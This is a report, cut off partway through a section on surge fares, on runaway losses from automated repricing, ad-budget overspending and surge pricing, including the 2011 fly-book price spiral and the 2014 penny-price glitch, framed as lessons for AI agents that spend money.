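# Runaway Spending and Pricing Failures in Automated Advertising and Commerce, and Their Lessons for AI Agents That Handle Money

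## How software came to set prices and spend advertising money

In automated commerce, a runaway incident is a loss that grows because a program keeps acting on an error faster than people notice it. For more than twenty years, online sellers and advertisers have let software set prices and bid for advertising without a person approving each step. This usually works, and no staff could make so many small decisions by hand. But repricing programs have sold goods for a penny and priced a textbook on fly genetics in the millions of dollars, and ad systems at Google and Meta have spent far more than customers planned. Companies now give similar powers to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. The older failures show what happens when software handles money unattended, and which limits worked.

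### Listings and repricers

On a marketplace such as Amazon, several sellers often offer the same product on one shared page. Amazon places one offer beside the button that adds the product to the basket and moves the others to a separate page. Sellers call this favoured position the Buy Box, and Amazon now calls it the Featured Offer. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) cites an estimate that 82% of Amazon's sales went through it. Amazon does not publish the algorithm that picks the winning offer. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) reports that Amazon has told US legislators the choice reflects price, delivery speed and the seller's performance. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict the winner from the data they could observe, low price mattered most. A seller whose price is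 a few cents too high can therefore lose much of a product's sales until the price changes.

A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. It reads rivals' current prices, applies a rule the seller chose in advance, and publishes the new price, repeating this whenever a rival's price changes. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, reproduce a typical rule from a tool named Prisync, which keeps the price €5 above the cheapest competitor's as long as that covers cost plus €5. They counted 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, some costing only a few dozen euros a month. Some tools are self-learning, meaning they try out prices and adjust to how customers and rivals respond. Fixed if-then rules remain far more common in online retail, according to Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) in *Rule-Based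 Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*.

Fixed rules can still combine in ways that are hard to foresee. For a laboratory experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues built a simplified copy of a commercial repricing dashboard. The user picks a starting price, a rule for when the seller holds the Buy Box, a rule for when it does not, and a response for when the calculated price falls outside the permitted range. Even with only nine possible prices, the whole numbers from 2 to 10, these four settings allow 67,068 distinct strategies. The price a seller charges depends on its own strategy and on its rival's, which it cannot look up in a real market. Two repricers that respond to each other's prices form a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its next input, so an error can grow with each pass.

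In the experiment, the range from 2 to 10 kept every such loop within bounds. Real sellers have to set their own bounds. Amazon's free repricer requires a price floor, the lowest price the software may set, but only recommends a ceiling, the highest price it may set. For sellers who set no ceiling, Amazon's *Automate pricing* says that prices will never go "significantly higher than recent prices", but gives no figure. The tool can raise prices as well as lower them. Amazon's *New Automate Pricing feature will help protect your margins* announced a feature that lets a rule follow a rising price at a shop outside Amazon when no other offer on Amazon meets the rule's criteria.

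Continuous repricing spread quickly. At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, Amazon's price-matching tool adjusted a price only once, so sellers who wanted continuous repricing had to write software or subscribe to an outside service. The researchers tracked 1,641 best-selling products in 2014 and 2015 and identified 543 sellers whose prices followed a target, such as the lowest competing offer, so closely that software was very probably setting them.

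### Auctions, bids and budgets

Advertising also came to rely on software, but earlier. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how, from 1994, websites sold advertisements under individually negotiated contracts, at a flat fee for a set number of showings, typically a thousand. The price per thousand showings, known as CPM, is still a standard measure of advertising cost. In 1997 the search company GoTo, later renamed Overture and then bought by Yahoo, began to auction keywords. Advertisers bid for a word, the highest bidder appeared at the top of the results, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked on its ad. The best bid was always one cent above the next advertiser's, which changed throughout the day, so advertisers used programs to update their bids.

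Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, used Overture's records to reconstruct this kind of bidding. On 18 July 2002, two advertisers' programs outbid each other on one keyword, a cent at a time, until the price reached one advertiser's maximum. That advertiser's program then dropped its bid to a cent above third place. The other program followed, staying one cent higher, and the climb began again. This sawtooth pattern appears for most keywords in a year of data. The bidding was wasteful, but bids did not rise without limit because each advertiser had set a maximum price per click. If neither had set one, the auction rules would not have stopped the climb.

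The auction Google introduced in February 2002 removed much of the reason for this back-and-forth bidding. It charged each advertiser just enough to stay ahead of the next one down. If three advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2 for two places on the page, the winners pay about $4 and $2 a click, and the top bidder gains nothing by lowering its bid slightly.

The modern auction runs every time someone searches. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a person typing "pizza delivery". The system finds the advertisements whose keywords match, discards any that are ineligible (because they target another country, for instance) or too low in quality, and ranks the rest by a score that combines the bid with the advertisement's quality and several other factors. The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for a click, and Google says the actual charge is often lower. Nobody can know in advance what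 an hour of advertising will cost, because that depends on how many people search, how many click and what competitors bid.

Advertisers usually care about the cost per sale, which is spending divided by the number of sales it brings in. In automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal such as a target cost per sale, and the platform's software chooses the bids. Google's *About automated bidding* describes a system that sets a separate bid for every search, using signals such as device, location and time of day to estimate how likely a click is to end in a purchase. The software also learns from the results of its earlier bids. This creates another feedback loop, so a wrong count of sales will distort later bids. Google warns that some sales will cost more than the target, so the target does not cap the price of any single sale. If the advertiser asks for as many sales as possible and sets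 no target, Google's software tries to spend the whole budget, and the budget becomes the main limit on how much an error can cost.

Google treats a campaign's daily budget as an average. For most campaigns, it may charge up to twice that amount in a day and up to 30.4 times that amount in a month (365 days divided by 12), according to Google's *About spending limits*. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* adds that advertisers cannot opt out or turn the average into a fixed daily cap. OpenAI, which sells advertising in ChatGPT, has adopted a similar scheme that allows up to twice the daily budget in a day and seven times the budget in a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday, according to its *Daily budgets*.

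A campaign can exceed even the doubled limit, because the system does not always detect at once that the campaign has reached it. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 budget, and therefore a $20 limit, receives $23 worth of clicks. Google bills $20 and absorbs the other $3.

### What counts as a runaway

The error behind a runaway incident may be as small as a misplaced decimal point, a broken sales counter or a rival's absurd price that repricing software uses without checking. A person who made the same mistake once would lose a little, but software repeats it at every search or price update and sometimes makes it larger.

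A lot of money is lost without any malfunction. A campaign that spends its budget as planned and sells very little is an ordinary bad result. Fraud, such as fake clicks, is deliberate, even when automation speeds it up. A high price set by software is not necessarily a malfunction either. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff found that firms that adopted repricers initially cut their prices by 16.93%. Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which raise a price at regular intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. These strategies worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

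A deliberate reset and a faulty rule may look the same to a customer, because in both cases the price jumps for no visible reason. Only the seller's settings and intentions distinguish them, and outsiders rarely see either, so some borderline cases will remain uncertain.

### The arithmetic of a loss

One formula covers all of these incidents:

**loss = rate of loss × stopping time − what is later recovered**

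For an advertiser, the rate of loss is its hourly spending minus the value of what that spending buys. For a shop that sells below cost, it is the number of orders per hour times the shortfall on each. The stopping time, counted from the start of the failure, is the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the system. Halting can take longer than people expect. Amazon warns that after a seller changes a rule in its repricer, up to an hour may pass before every product under that rule has its new price. Recovery includes refunds from the platform and orders the seller cancels.

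A hypothetical furniture shop normally spends $20 an hour on advertising. The owner raised the daily budget for a sale and forgot to lower it afterward. At 1 a.m., a change to the website makes every visit count as a purchase. The bidding software raises its bids in response to these false purchases, and spending jumps to $500 an hour, all of it on worthless clicks. The owner sees the figures at 11 a.m. and takes half an hour to find the cause and pause the campaign. The last ads disappear half an hour later. Eleven hours at $500 an hour comes to $5,500. If the platform refunds $1,000, the shop loses $4,500.

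Several kinds of limit could have reduced it. A spend cap stops spending at a fixed total. A rate limit restricts how much a system can spend, or how many actions it can take, in a given period. An anomaly trigger raises an alarm or halts the system when a value is too far from normal. The table applies one measure at a time and counts the refund only in the last row.

| Measure | What it acts on | Loss |
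|---|---|---|
| None | | $500 × 11 hours = $5,500 |
| Spend cap of $2,000 | The total | $2,000, reached after 4 hours |
| Rate limit of $100 an hour | The rate of loss | $100 × 11 hours = $1,100 |
| Anomaly trigger that halts the campaign after 90 minutes | The stopping time | $500 × 1.5 hours = $750 |
| Refund of $1,000 | Recovery | $5,500 − $1,000 = $4,500 |

The order of the results depends on the invented numbers. If the owner had stopped the campaign within an hour, the loss would have been $500 and the cap would have made no difference. The measures also fail in different circumstances. A cap works while everyone is asleep, but only if someone set it at a sensible level. An anomaly trigger works only if the fault looks unusual, so spending at 25 times the normal level is easy to detect and spending at one and a half times is much harder.

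The example also assumes a steady rate of loss, but a feedback loop can make the rate climb. Suppose the loss is $10 in the first hour and each later hour's loss is double the one before. The total after $n$ hours is $10 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is $10,230 after ten hours and $20,470 after eleven. Stopping an hour sooner, after ten hours, would save about half the money, compared with one eleventh at a steady $500 an hour.

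If a price is too high, the seller only loses sales, but a price below cost loses money on every order, and orders arrive faster the lower the price falls.

### How good the evidence is

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from press reports, company statements, sellers' own accounts and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Some of these sources repeat one another, so there are fewer independent accounts than there seem to be. The database's *Incident 696*, on overspending at Meta, rests on a single article in The Verge. The entry's title includes the word "reportedly", but its description presents the overspending as fact. For the fly-genetics book, the database reprints Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011), which retells a blog post by the biologist Michael Eisen. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on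 Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes the Financial Times, which had relied on the same post. Details also change in the retelling. Chen and colleagues mention a used textbook, but in Wired's account the two copies with extreme prices were new.

Each kind of source also has something at stake. Platforms hold the logs and have reason to play down failures. Sellers know what they lost but can often only guess at the cause, and some are seeking compensation. Rival vendors supply some of the damage estimates, and frightening figures help sell their products. Small losses mostly go unreported. When Google absorbs $3 of excess clicks, the difference appears in a report inside the advertiser's account, and a seller who gets a quiet refund has little reason to call a journalist. The known cases are therefore disproportionately large or strange, and nobody can use them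 to work out how often automated pricing or bidding fails. They are more reliable evidence of how a failure unfolds, particularly where the prices were public. Eisen, for example, worked out both booksellers' pricing rules by checking the product page from day to day.

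## Repricing software: prices that climb without limit and prices that fall to a penny

### The book about flies

Eisen followed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book by Peter Lawrence that developmental biologists consulted regularly. In April 2011 a researcher in Eisen's laboratory looked for an extra copy on Amazon and found 15 used ones, from $35.54, and two new ones. One seller, profnath, was asking $1,730,045.91 for a new copy, and another, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's blog post *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

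Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, writes that he first took the prices for a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By that evening, bordeebook's price had reached $3,536,675.57. He kept checking and found that once a day, profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

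These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the climb. If bordeebook's price is P, profnath sets its price at 0.9983 × P. Bordeebook then sets its price at 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.2684 × P. Each cycle therefore raised bordeebook's price by almost 27%. The table starts from the prices on the first day and applies the two rules in turn.

| Cycles completed | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
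|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.730 | 2.198 |
| 1 | 2.194 | 2.788 |
| 2 | 2.783 | 3.537 |
| 5 | 5.681 | 7.218 |
| 10 | 18.652 | 23.699 |

For ten cycles the calculation is

**$2,198,177.95 × 1.268429¹⁰ ≈ $23,698,700**

This is within $50 of the highest price Eisen recorded, $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the multipliers can account for the difference. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes a CNN report that he watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits one cycle a day.

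The price must have started climbing long before Eisen saw it. At the same daily pace, the two rules would have taken 41 days to raise an ordinary price of about $135 to $2.2 million. Nobody at either shop seems to have looked at the listing during that time.

Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who has the book and wants to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because it guaranteed that a cheaper copy was always on sale. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. If an order came in, it would buy profnath's copy and send it on, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Bordeebook had far more customer feedback than most sellers, and some buyers will pay extra for a seller they trust. If Eisen was right, an order at the peak would have obliged bordeebook to buy profnath's copy for $18.65 million. His explanation is plausible,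 but he could see only the prices.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. This was still 27% above profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. Anderson says in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that it was profnath, which is likely, although Eisen had seen only the price change. Anderson also reports that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old multipliers do not produce that figure from $106.23, so at least one seller had probably changed something. When Adweek looked, profnath no longer had a copy for sale and bordeebook was asking $976.98.

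### When a loop climbs and when it falls

The same arithmetic applies to any two sellers who price against each other. Suppose one sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival answers with *b* times the new price. After *n* cycles, a starting price P has become

**P × (a × b)ⁿ**

If a × b is greater than 1, prices climb. If it is less than 1, they fall until they reach a seller's price floor or, if there is none, the lowest price the marketplace accepts. Prices hold steady only if the product is exactly 1. A markup of about 0.17%, less than two cents on a $10 book, would have offset Profnath's 0.17% discount, but Bordeebook's markup on the same book would have been $2.71.

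Pricing above a competitor is not in itself a mistake. Chen and colleagues found Amazon keeping one of its own products slightly above the lowest competing price, and a number of sellers staying 15–30% above Amazon's price, possibly to cover the commission Amazon charges them. These rules are harmless as long as the competitor's price depends on something else, such as its costs. They become dangerous when the competitor also bases its price on the seller's, and neither can see the other's rule.

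If someone had listed a third new copy at $40, the fly book's price would probably have stopped climbing at once, because profnath's rule presumably based its price on the lowest competing one. Rare goods with two sellers are therefore more prone to such spirals than popular goods with twenty. But larger groups are not necessarily safe, and Eisen expected that three or more interacting sellers could produce stranger patterns that would be harder to work out.

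Falling prices follow the same formula, but the usual discounts are small, so the fall is slower. If two sellers each set their price at 0.9983 times the other's, each cycle multiplies prices by about 0.9966, and they halve after 204 cycles. At one cycle a day that takes nearly seven months, which gives both sellers plenty of time to notice.

Software can run much faster than that. According to its documentation at the time of Chen and colleagues' study, Amazon allowed sellers to update a price every 20 minutes. At that rate, the halving would take less than three days, and the fly book would have gone from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in three hours and 20 minutes. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* argued in 2011 that the loop stayed somewhat under control because the sellers seemed to check prices only once a day.

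Prices climb less explosively under rules that add or subtract a fixed sum, because the increase is the same in every cycle. If one seller stays €5 above the cheapest competitor, as in the Prisync rule, and a rival undercuts that seller by one cent, the price rises by €4.99 per cycle. Ten cycles add €49.90, whether the product started at €20 or €2,000. The price of a cheap product can still become absurd within days.

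Other people can also exploit a predictable pricing rule. Eisen wrote that he and his acquaintances soon began to think of ways to take advantage of prices they could forecast to the fifth digit. Some sellers may already do this. A reader's comment on ChannelX (2014), a news site for online sellers, describes a man who told a radio programme that he cut his own prices so that competitors' repricing software would lower theirs. Once they had sold out at a thin margin, he raised his prices again. The story is third-hand, but the method requires only that the competitors' software follow any price cut.

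### The hour at a penny

The fly book cost its sellers little or nothing, because nobody is known to have bought a copy at those prices. Small businesses that used RepricerExpress to set their Amazon prices were less fortunate. At about 7 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, the repricer, made by a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, began sending Amazon wrong prices, some as low as 1p, and shoppers quickly spread the word on social media.

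Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games as MB Housewares, learned of the glitch when a competitor telephoned. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. He told The Guardian, in *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*, that the stock involved could be worth anywhere from £50,000 to £100,000, but that he could not work it out. More than £30,000 worth had already gone out or was marked as dispatched. One customer ordered 95 board games at 99p each instead of £12.99, a shortfall of £1,140.

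Judith Blackford of Kiddymania, a fancy dress shop, received 150 orders at once. Her account eventually showed 675 items sold at 1p each, some of which should have cost £100. She estimated her loss at £15,000 to £20,000. At TV Village in Scotland, a customer ordered 59 mobile phones for 59p, which the owner, Stephen Palmer, valued at £1,500. He discovered the problem from a flurry of sales notifications. None of these sellers mentioned a warning from the repricer.

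The most exact figure comes from the video game retailer Go2Games. Its owner, Craig Constantinides, told Channel 4 News that the company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Most of the other figures are estimates that worried owners made within days, before they knew how many orders Amazon would cancel. These estimates may also be based on normal selling prices, which would overstate what the stock had cost the sellers.

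The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch*, citing Sky News, gives Blackford's loss as about £20,000. Fortune, citing City AM, reports that an unnamed fancy dress company lost over $30,000. This is almost certainly the same business, with its loss given in dollars.

New prices were correct within about an hour of the first report, according to a statement by RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, that ChannelX printed in full. The press gave an hour as the length of the incident, but restoring the prices that were already wrong took a few hours more. Channel 4 News quotes an email that RepricerExpress sent its customers at 11:08 p.m., four hours after the failure began, saying that it was still replacing incorrect prices. One seller said his entire stock had gone in under two hours. Halting a repricer does not correct the prices it has already published, so the time it takes to stop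 a loss of this kind includes the time it takes to repair them.

Many of the sellers kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, so their orders also went through a second automated system, which Amazon uses to pack and ship goods for sellers. Palmer said that one of his 1p orders went out 24 hours after he had asked Amazon to stop it. A luckier seller commented on ChannelX that it had spotted one order at the wrong price and set its available quantity to zero. The seller added that its own packers check prices and would have held back such orders.

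### How many sellers, and what went wrong

Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) gives the largest estimate of the damage, up to 75 million items and about 2,000 sellers. The item count came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress, and refers to listings, not sales. At 75 million, the average would be about 37,500 listings per seller, which is a lot for the small family businesses in the news reports.

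The day before, Feedvisor's own website had given a lower figure of "hundreds" of sellers, in a post titled *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (Ben-David, 2014). The post also promised that Feedvisor's customers were completely safe from such errors. The seller who caught the error early said that only a section of its stock was at 1p, mainly on Amazon's German site. The 75 million figure is best treated as a competitor's upper bound.

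The cause is also uncertain. Fortune reported that the software had "generated a self-reinforcing loop" that cut prices to a penny, but it named no source and had not received a reply from the company. Channel 4 News said the cause was still unclear. The marketing agency Tinuiti noted that RepricerExpress had given no official explanation, then repeated Fortune's. Doherty stated only that a problem had caused incorrect prices to reach Amazon and that the company was still investigating.

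The speed of the collapse makes an ordinary price war unlikely. If Amazon's limit of one update every 20 minutes already applied, each seller could change a price about three times in the hour. A few sellers undercutting each other by pennies could not bring a £12.99 game near 1p in that time. A loop inside RepricerExpress's system could have run faster before any price reached Amazon. A simpler error, such as writing one wrong value to many listings, would also explain the speed, though not why Le Corre's board games sold for 99p. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

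Neither explanation fully accounts for the failure. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the software was never supposed to go below the minimum price a seller had set. For sellers who had set one, something must have both produced the low price and bypassed the minimum.

EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* mentions a similar failure at a repricing service in 2012, which reportedly affected 100 merchants. Ben-David describes what is probably the same event, a 15-minute fault that summer that led to dozens of penny orders. The 2014 failure may have done more damage largely because it lasted longer and fell on a Friday evening in the Christmas shopping period.

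A repricer can also publish a ruinous price by correctly applying its rule to wrong data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated discussion on Amazon's European seller forum, sellers complained that the featured offer's price was appearing with random delivery charges. A repricer that compares totals including delivery may cut the price of the goods to make up for a charge that does not exist. One seller reported selling hundreds of product lines at 50p to £1. The sellers blamed Amazon, and the thread contains only their account.

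### A maximum price in the wrong place

One night in May 2010, the pricing engine at 6pm.com mistakenly capped prices for much of the site's range at $49.95, so an item that should have cost $200 lost three quarters of its price. 6pm.com was a discount shop for branded goods and a sister site of the shoe retailer Zappos. The engine set prices across the site using rules written by staff, and the error involved no competitor or loop.

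Aaron Magness, a marketing director at Zappos, explained the error in a blog post that Social Media Today reproduces. The error began at midnight and lasted until about 6 a.m. Pacific time, when staff noticed it and shut down the whole site to fix it. He put the loss from selling "so many items so far under cost" at more than $1.6 million, which is about $267,000 an hour.

Magness first wrote that the cap had applied to everything on the site. He later corrected this, saying that the error had affected only items exclusive to 6pm.com, which were the vast majority, and not those that Zappos also sold. In the same correction, he confirmed the loss of over $1.6 million. Tony Hsieh, the chief executive of Zappos, repeated the figure in a statement printed in CustomerThink's *A $1.6 million dollar whoops from 6pm.com*. The Register (2010) also relied on the company. The figure is consistently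 reported, but it comes from the company, and nobody outside has published a check of it.

Hsieh explained the cause more precisely than RepricerExpress ever did. Entering a new rule required "near-programmer skills", and whoever wrote this one left out a few symbols, so the engine applied the maximum price to far more products than intended. He promised an easier interface and more checks. The company chose to honour the orders and bore the loss itself.

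A price ceiling would have stopped the fly book at a sensible figure, but at 6pm.com a ceiling caused the loss. The pricing engine treated the $49.95 ceiling as a valid instruction and could not detect that it was below what many of the goods had cost. The prices were equally wrong from just after midnight until six, so the loss depended on how many people shopped during those hours.

### What research says about interacting rules

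Researchers foresaw price loops more than a decade before the fly book. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated a market with five automated sellers. A quarter of the buyers checked one price, a quarter checked two, and half compared all five. Each buyer had a maximum price between 0 and 1, and the goods cost nothing to produce.

In one version, every seller chose the price that would earn the most until a competitor next changed its price. The sellers undercut one another until the price reached about 0.02. A seller could then earn more by charging 0.5 and selling only to buyers who checked no other shop, so prices jumped and the undercutting began again. The cycle resembles the sawtooth in Overture's keyword auctions. Prices never rose or fell without limit because each program, unlike the booksellers' fixed multipliers, had enough information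 about buyers to calculate when a price was too low to be worthwhile.

The simulation also showed why sellers might adopt aggressive rules that leave them all worse off. A much simpler program kept moving its price in one direction until profits fell, then reversed. Five sellers using it earned an average of 0.0387 each, compared with 0.0337 for five undercutters. But a single undercutter among four of the simpler programs earned 0.0690, while the others' earnings dropped to 0.0225. Each seller therefore had a reason to switch to undercutting, even though they would all earn less once everyone switched.

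Among sellers that undercut each other, the one that repriced fastest made the most money, so Kephart and colleagues expected sellers to keep trying to reprice faster than their rivals. Faster repricing is profitable when the software works, but it makes faults more expensive because people have less time to notice them.

Kephart and colleagues warned of an "endless pricing loop". The bookseller Books.com calculated a price only when a customer asked for one, by checking the prices at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and going slightly lower. If Borders had adopted the same method, each shop would have needed the other's price before it could set its own. The researchers suggested replacing these mutual checks with an auction in which booksellers bid for each customer's order.

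Data from a real marketplace show that prices change more often when software sets them. In Chen and colleagues' measurements from 2014 and 2015, the Buy Box price never changed for 20% of products without a detected algorithmic seller, compared with 2% of products with one. Algorithmic sellers made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those that had changed a product's price at least 20 times. The 38% figure partly reflects the method, which classed sellers as algorithmic only if they had made at least 20 changes.

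These data are a poor guide to how often prices run away. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose best-selling products with many competitors, whereas the fly book was out of print and had two sellers of new copies. They also checked most prices every 25 minutes, so they could have missed a brief fault between readings. The figures are also more than ten years old. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, still cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of some 1,600 top products on Amazon in 2015. According to the review, it is an open question when automated pricing leads to inefficient cycles or chaotic prices.

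Recent work has focused on whether software keeps prices too high for consumers. In a laboratory experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, pairs of participants set pricing rules that then competed for 50 rounds without further intervention. Some participants saw a warning about price wars like those that commercial repricers display. Others could choose from ready-made rules or ask a language model for advice. Most of these additions raised market prices, mainly because participants chose higher starting prices and less aggressive rules. Average prices were highest when the researchers gave participants a tit-for-tat rule, which responds to a competitor's move in kind. A menu of ready-made rules did not raise prices any further. A software vendor that tries to protect sellers from price wars can therefore raise prices for shoppers.

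The same dashboard shows how much a rule's behavior at its limits can affect prices. Suppose both sellers always price one unit below the other, within the permitted range of 2 to 10. If both rules stay at the minimum once they reach it, the price falls to 2 and remains there. If both jump to the maximum instead, the price falls to 2, returns to 10 and falls again for as long as the software runs. Only this one setting differs between the two markets, and an owner might fill it in without much thought.

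Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the rules and compete with one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often chose tit-for-tat and reached substantially higher prices than the human participants. Models without reasoning ability more often chose undercutting and ended up with low prices.

Language models can also set each price themselves. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulated language-model agents competing against simple programs that undercut their competitors. The agents quickly learned to post a high price, and the programs priced just below it, which kept prices above cost. When only language-model agents competed, the result depended on their setup. Some groups came close to the price a monopolist would charge. Others, which worked from summaries of past prices and could see what their rivals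 charged, fell to the competitive level.

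## Dynamic pricing that works as designed and still fails: surge fares and Zillow's house purchases

The misplaced maximum price at 6pm.com came from a rule that staff entered incorrectly, and correcting it ended the problem. Uber's fares during emergencies and Zillow's purchases of thousands of overpriced houses were different, because the software worked as designed. It applied the rule its owner chose, but the owner rejected the result because the rule had a bad objective or left out something important. Searching for bugs does not reveal this kind of failure, so someone has to notice that the outcome itself is wrong.

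### How a surge fare rises

The ride-hailing company Uber automatically raises its fares when more people in an area want rides than its drivers there can carry. It multiplies the normal fare by a number called the surge multiplier. Some riders then wait, walk or take a bus, while some drivers head for the area to earn more. The multiplier falls as the gap between the demand for rides and what the drivers can carry narrows.

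Suppose 100 people in one district want a ride on a wet evening and 60 drivers are free. At double the normal fare, 25 riders give up and 15 more drivers arrive, which leaves 75 of each. Now suppose the same 100 people are running from a gunman. Few give up because of the price, and many drivers stay away or cannot get past the police. Doubling the fare might leave 95 riders and 62 drivers, so the multiplier keeps climbing. Fares therefore rise most when riders have the least choice. The calculation uses only the number of requests and the number of cars, so it can raise fares during a siege just as it does after a concert.

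### Sydney and later emergencies

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people hurried to leave the business district. CNNMoney (2014) reported that Uber's fares quadrupled. The Tribune, citing the technology site Mashable, reported a minimum fare of A$100 (US$82) and added that the app's explanation for the increase was "Demand is off the charts!" Uber at first defended the fares as a way to bring in drivers. After an outcry on social media, it promised refunds and free rides out of the centre.

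Uber published its own account eight days later in *An Apology* (Curran, 2014). The post explains that surge pricing started automatically as requests increased, and it mentions no technical fault. Staff did not stop the surge immediately, which the post calls "the wrong decision". In the end, nobody paid to leave the business district that Monday, and Uber refunded all the surge charges from earlier in the day.

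Surge pricing also raised fares in later emergencies. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber took almost an hour to turn it off. Uber's London manager said this happened at about 10:50 p.m., according to Fortune (2017). Davalos (2022) reports that fares spiked after a shooting on the Brooklyn subway before Uber and Lyft switched surge pricing off in the neighbourhood. When Sydney's trains stopped on 8 March 2023, one stranded passenger reported a fare of $216 for a trip that usually cost $20. The surge ran automatically for about an hour, according to The New Daily (2023), and Uber said that nobody had notified it of the breakdown.

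The delays in Sydney and London occurred because people needed time to learn what had happened and act on it. In June 2023, New South Wales tried to shorten that time by giving Uber's security centre a direct contact in the state's transport control centre. Uber agreed to keep limiting surge fares until other transport was running and demand had eased. Some surge pricing will continue during disruptions to attract drivers, according to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. The announcement does not give a maximum fare.

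### The New York agreement

New York already had a numerical limit by then. After Hurricane Sandy hit the city in 2012, critics accused Uber of price gouging, or charging too much for essentials in an emergency. A state law from the late 1970s forbids "unconscionably excessive prices" during an "abnormal disruption of the market", such as a storm, power failure or strike that leads to a declared state of emergency. On 8 July 2014, Uber and the state's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, agreed how this law would apply to surge pricing.

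City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* gives the fullest press account of the rule. During a disruption, Uber may charge no more than the normal range of its prices over the preceding 60 days, excluding the "three highest prices charged on different days". The "different days" condition matters because a single New Year's Eve could produce hundreds of very high fares, and removing only the top three would leave the rest of that night in the range.

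The table illustrates the limit with hypothetical figures for the highest multiplier on each of the busiest days in the 60 days before a blizzard.

| Day | Highest multiplier | Counts towards the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| New Year's Eve | 6.0 | No |
| Night of a large concert | 4.5 | No |
| A wet Friday | 4.0 | No |
| Fourth-busiest day | 3.5 | Yes, and sets the cap |
| The other 56 days | 3.4 or less | Yes |

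A ride that normally costs $20 would cost $100 if the blizzard pushed the multiplier to 5, but the rule limits the fare to $70. After two quiet months in which the fourth-highest day reached only 1.8, the same ride could cost no more than $36. The limit therefore protects riders least where surges are frequent.

The figures in the table are close to real ones. In a later snow emergency in New York City, Uber capped fares at 3.5 times normal for its cheaper UberX service and 2.8 times for Uber Black, according to Digital Trends. A cap of 3.5 would have cut the reported Sydney fares, at four times normal, by only an eighth. It would not have lowered Uber's fares in September 2016, when they nearly doubled after a bomb injured dozens of people in Manhattan (Roberts, 2016, *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*).

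The agreement ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. Uber also announced a similar policy for the rest of the country. VentureBeat reports that under this policy, emergency prices would stay below those of the three most expensive non-emergency days in the previous two months. Excluding earlier emergencies prevents one storm from raising the limit for the next.

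In March 2023 a later Attorney General, Letitia James, proposed a much tighter test. The New York State Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Price Gouging Rules to Protect Consumers* (2023) says that an increase of more than 10% during a disruption could count as gouging, although a company could defend it by showing higher costs. For services whose prices change constantly, the increase would be measured from the median price at the same time one week earlier. Restaurant Dive describes the benchmark slightly differently, as the median for the same time of day and area over the whole preceding week. If the median for the example ride was $24, any fare above $26.40 could count as gouging. The 2014 rule would have allowed $70 because it starts from the top of the recent price range rather than the middle.

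The state still relies heavily on complaints. Before a coastal storm in September 2026, James asked residents to report excessive price increases for essentials, including hotel rooms and transport (*New York warns against price gouging during coastal storm*, 2026). Comparing a fare with a normal one has also become harder. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft showed different customers very different prices for the same trip, so one customer's fare may be more than 10% above another's before any emergency begins.

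### Whether the higher fare helps

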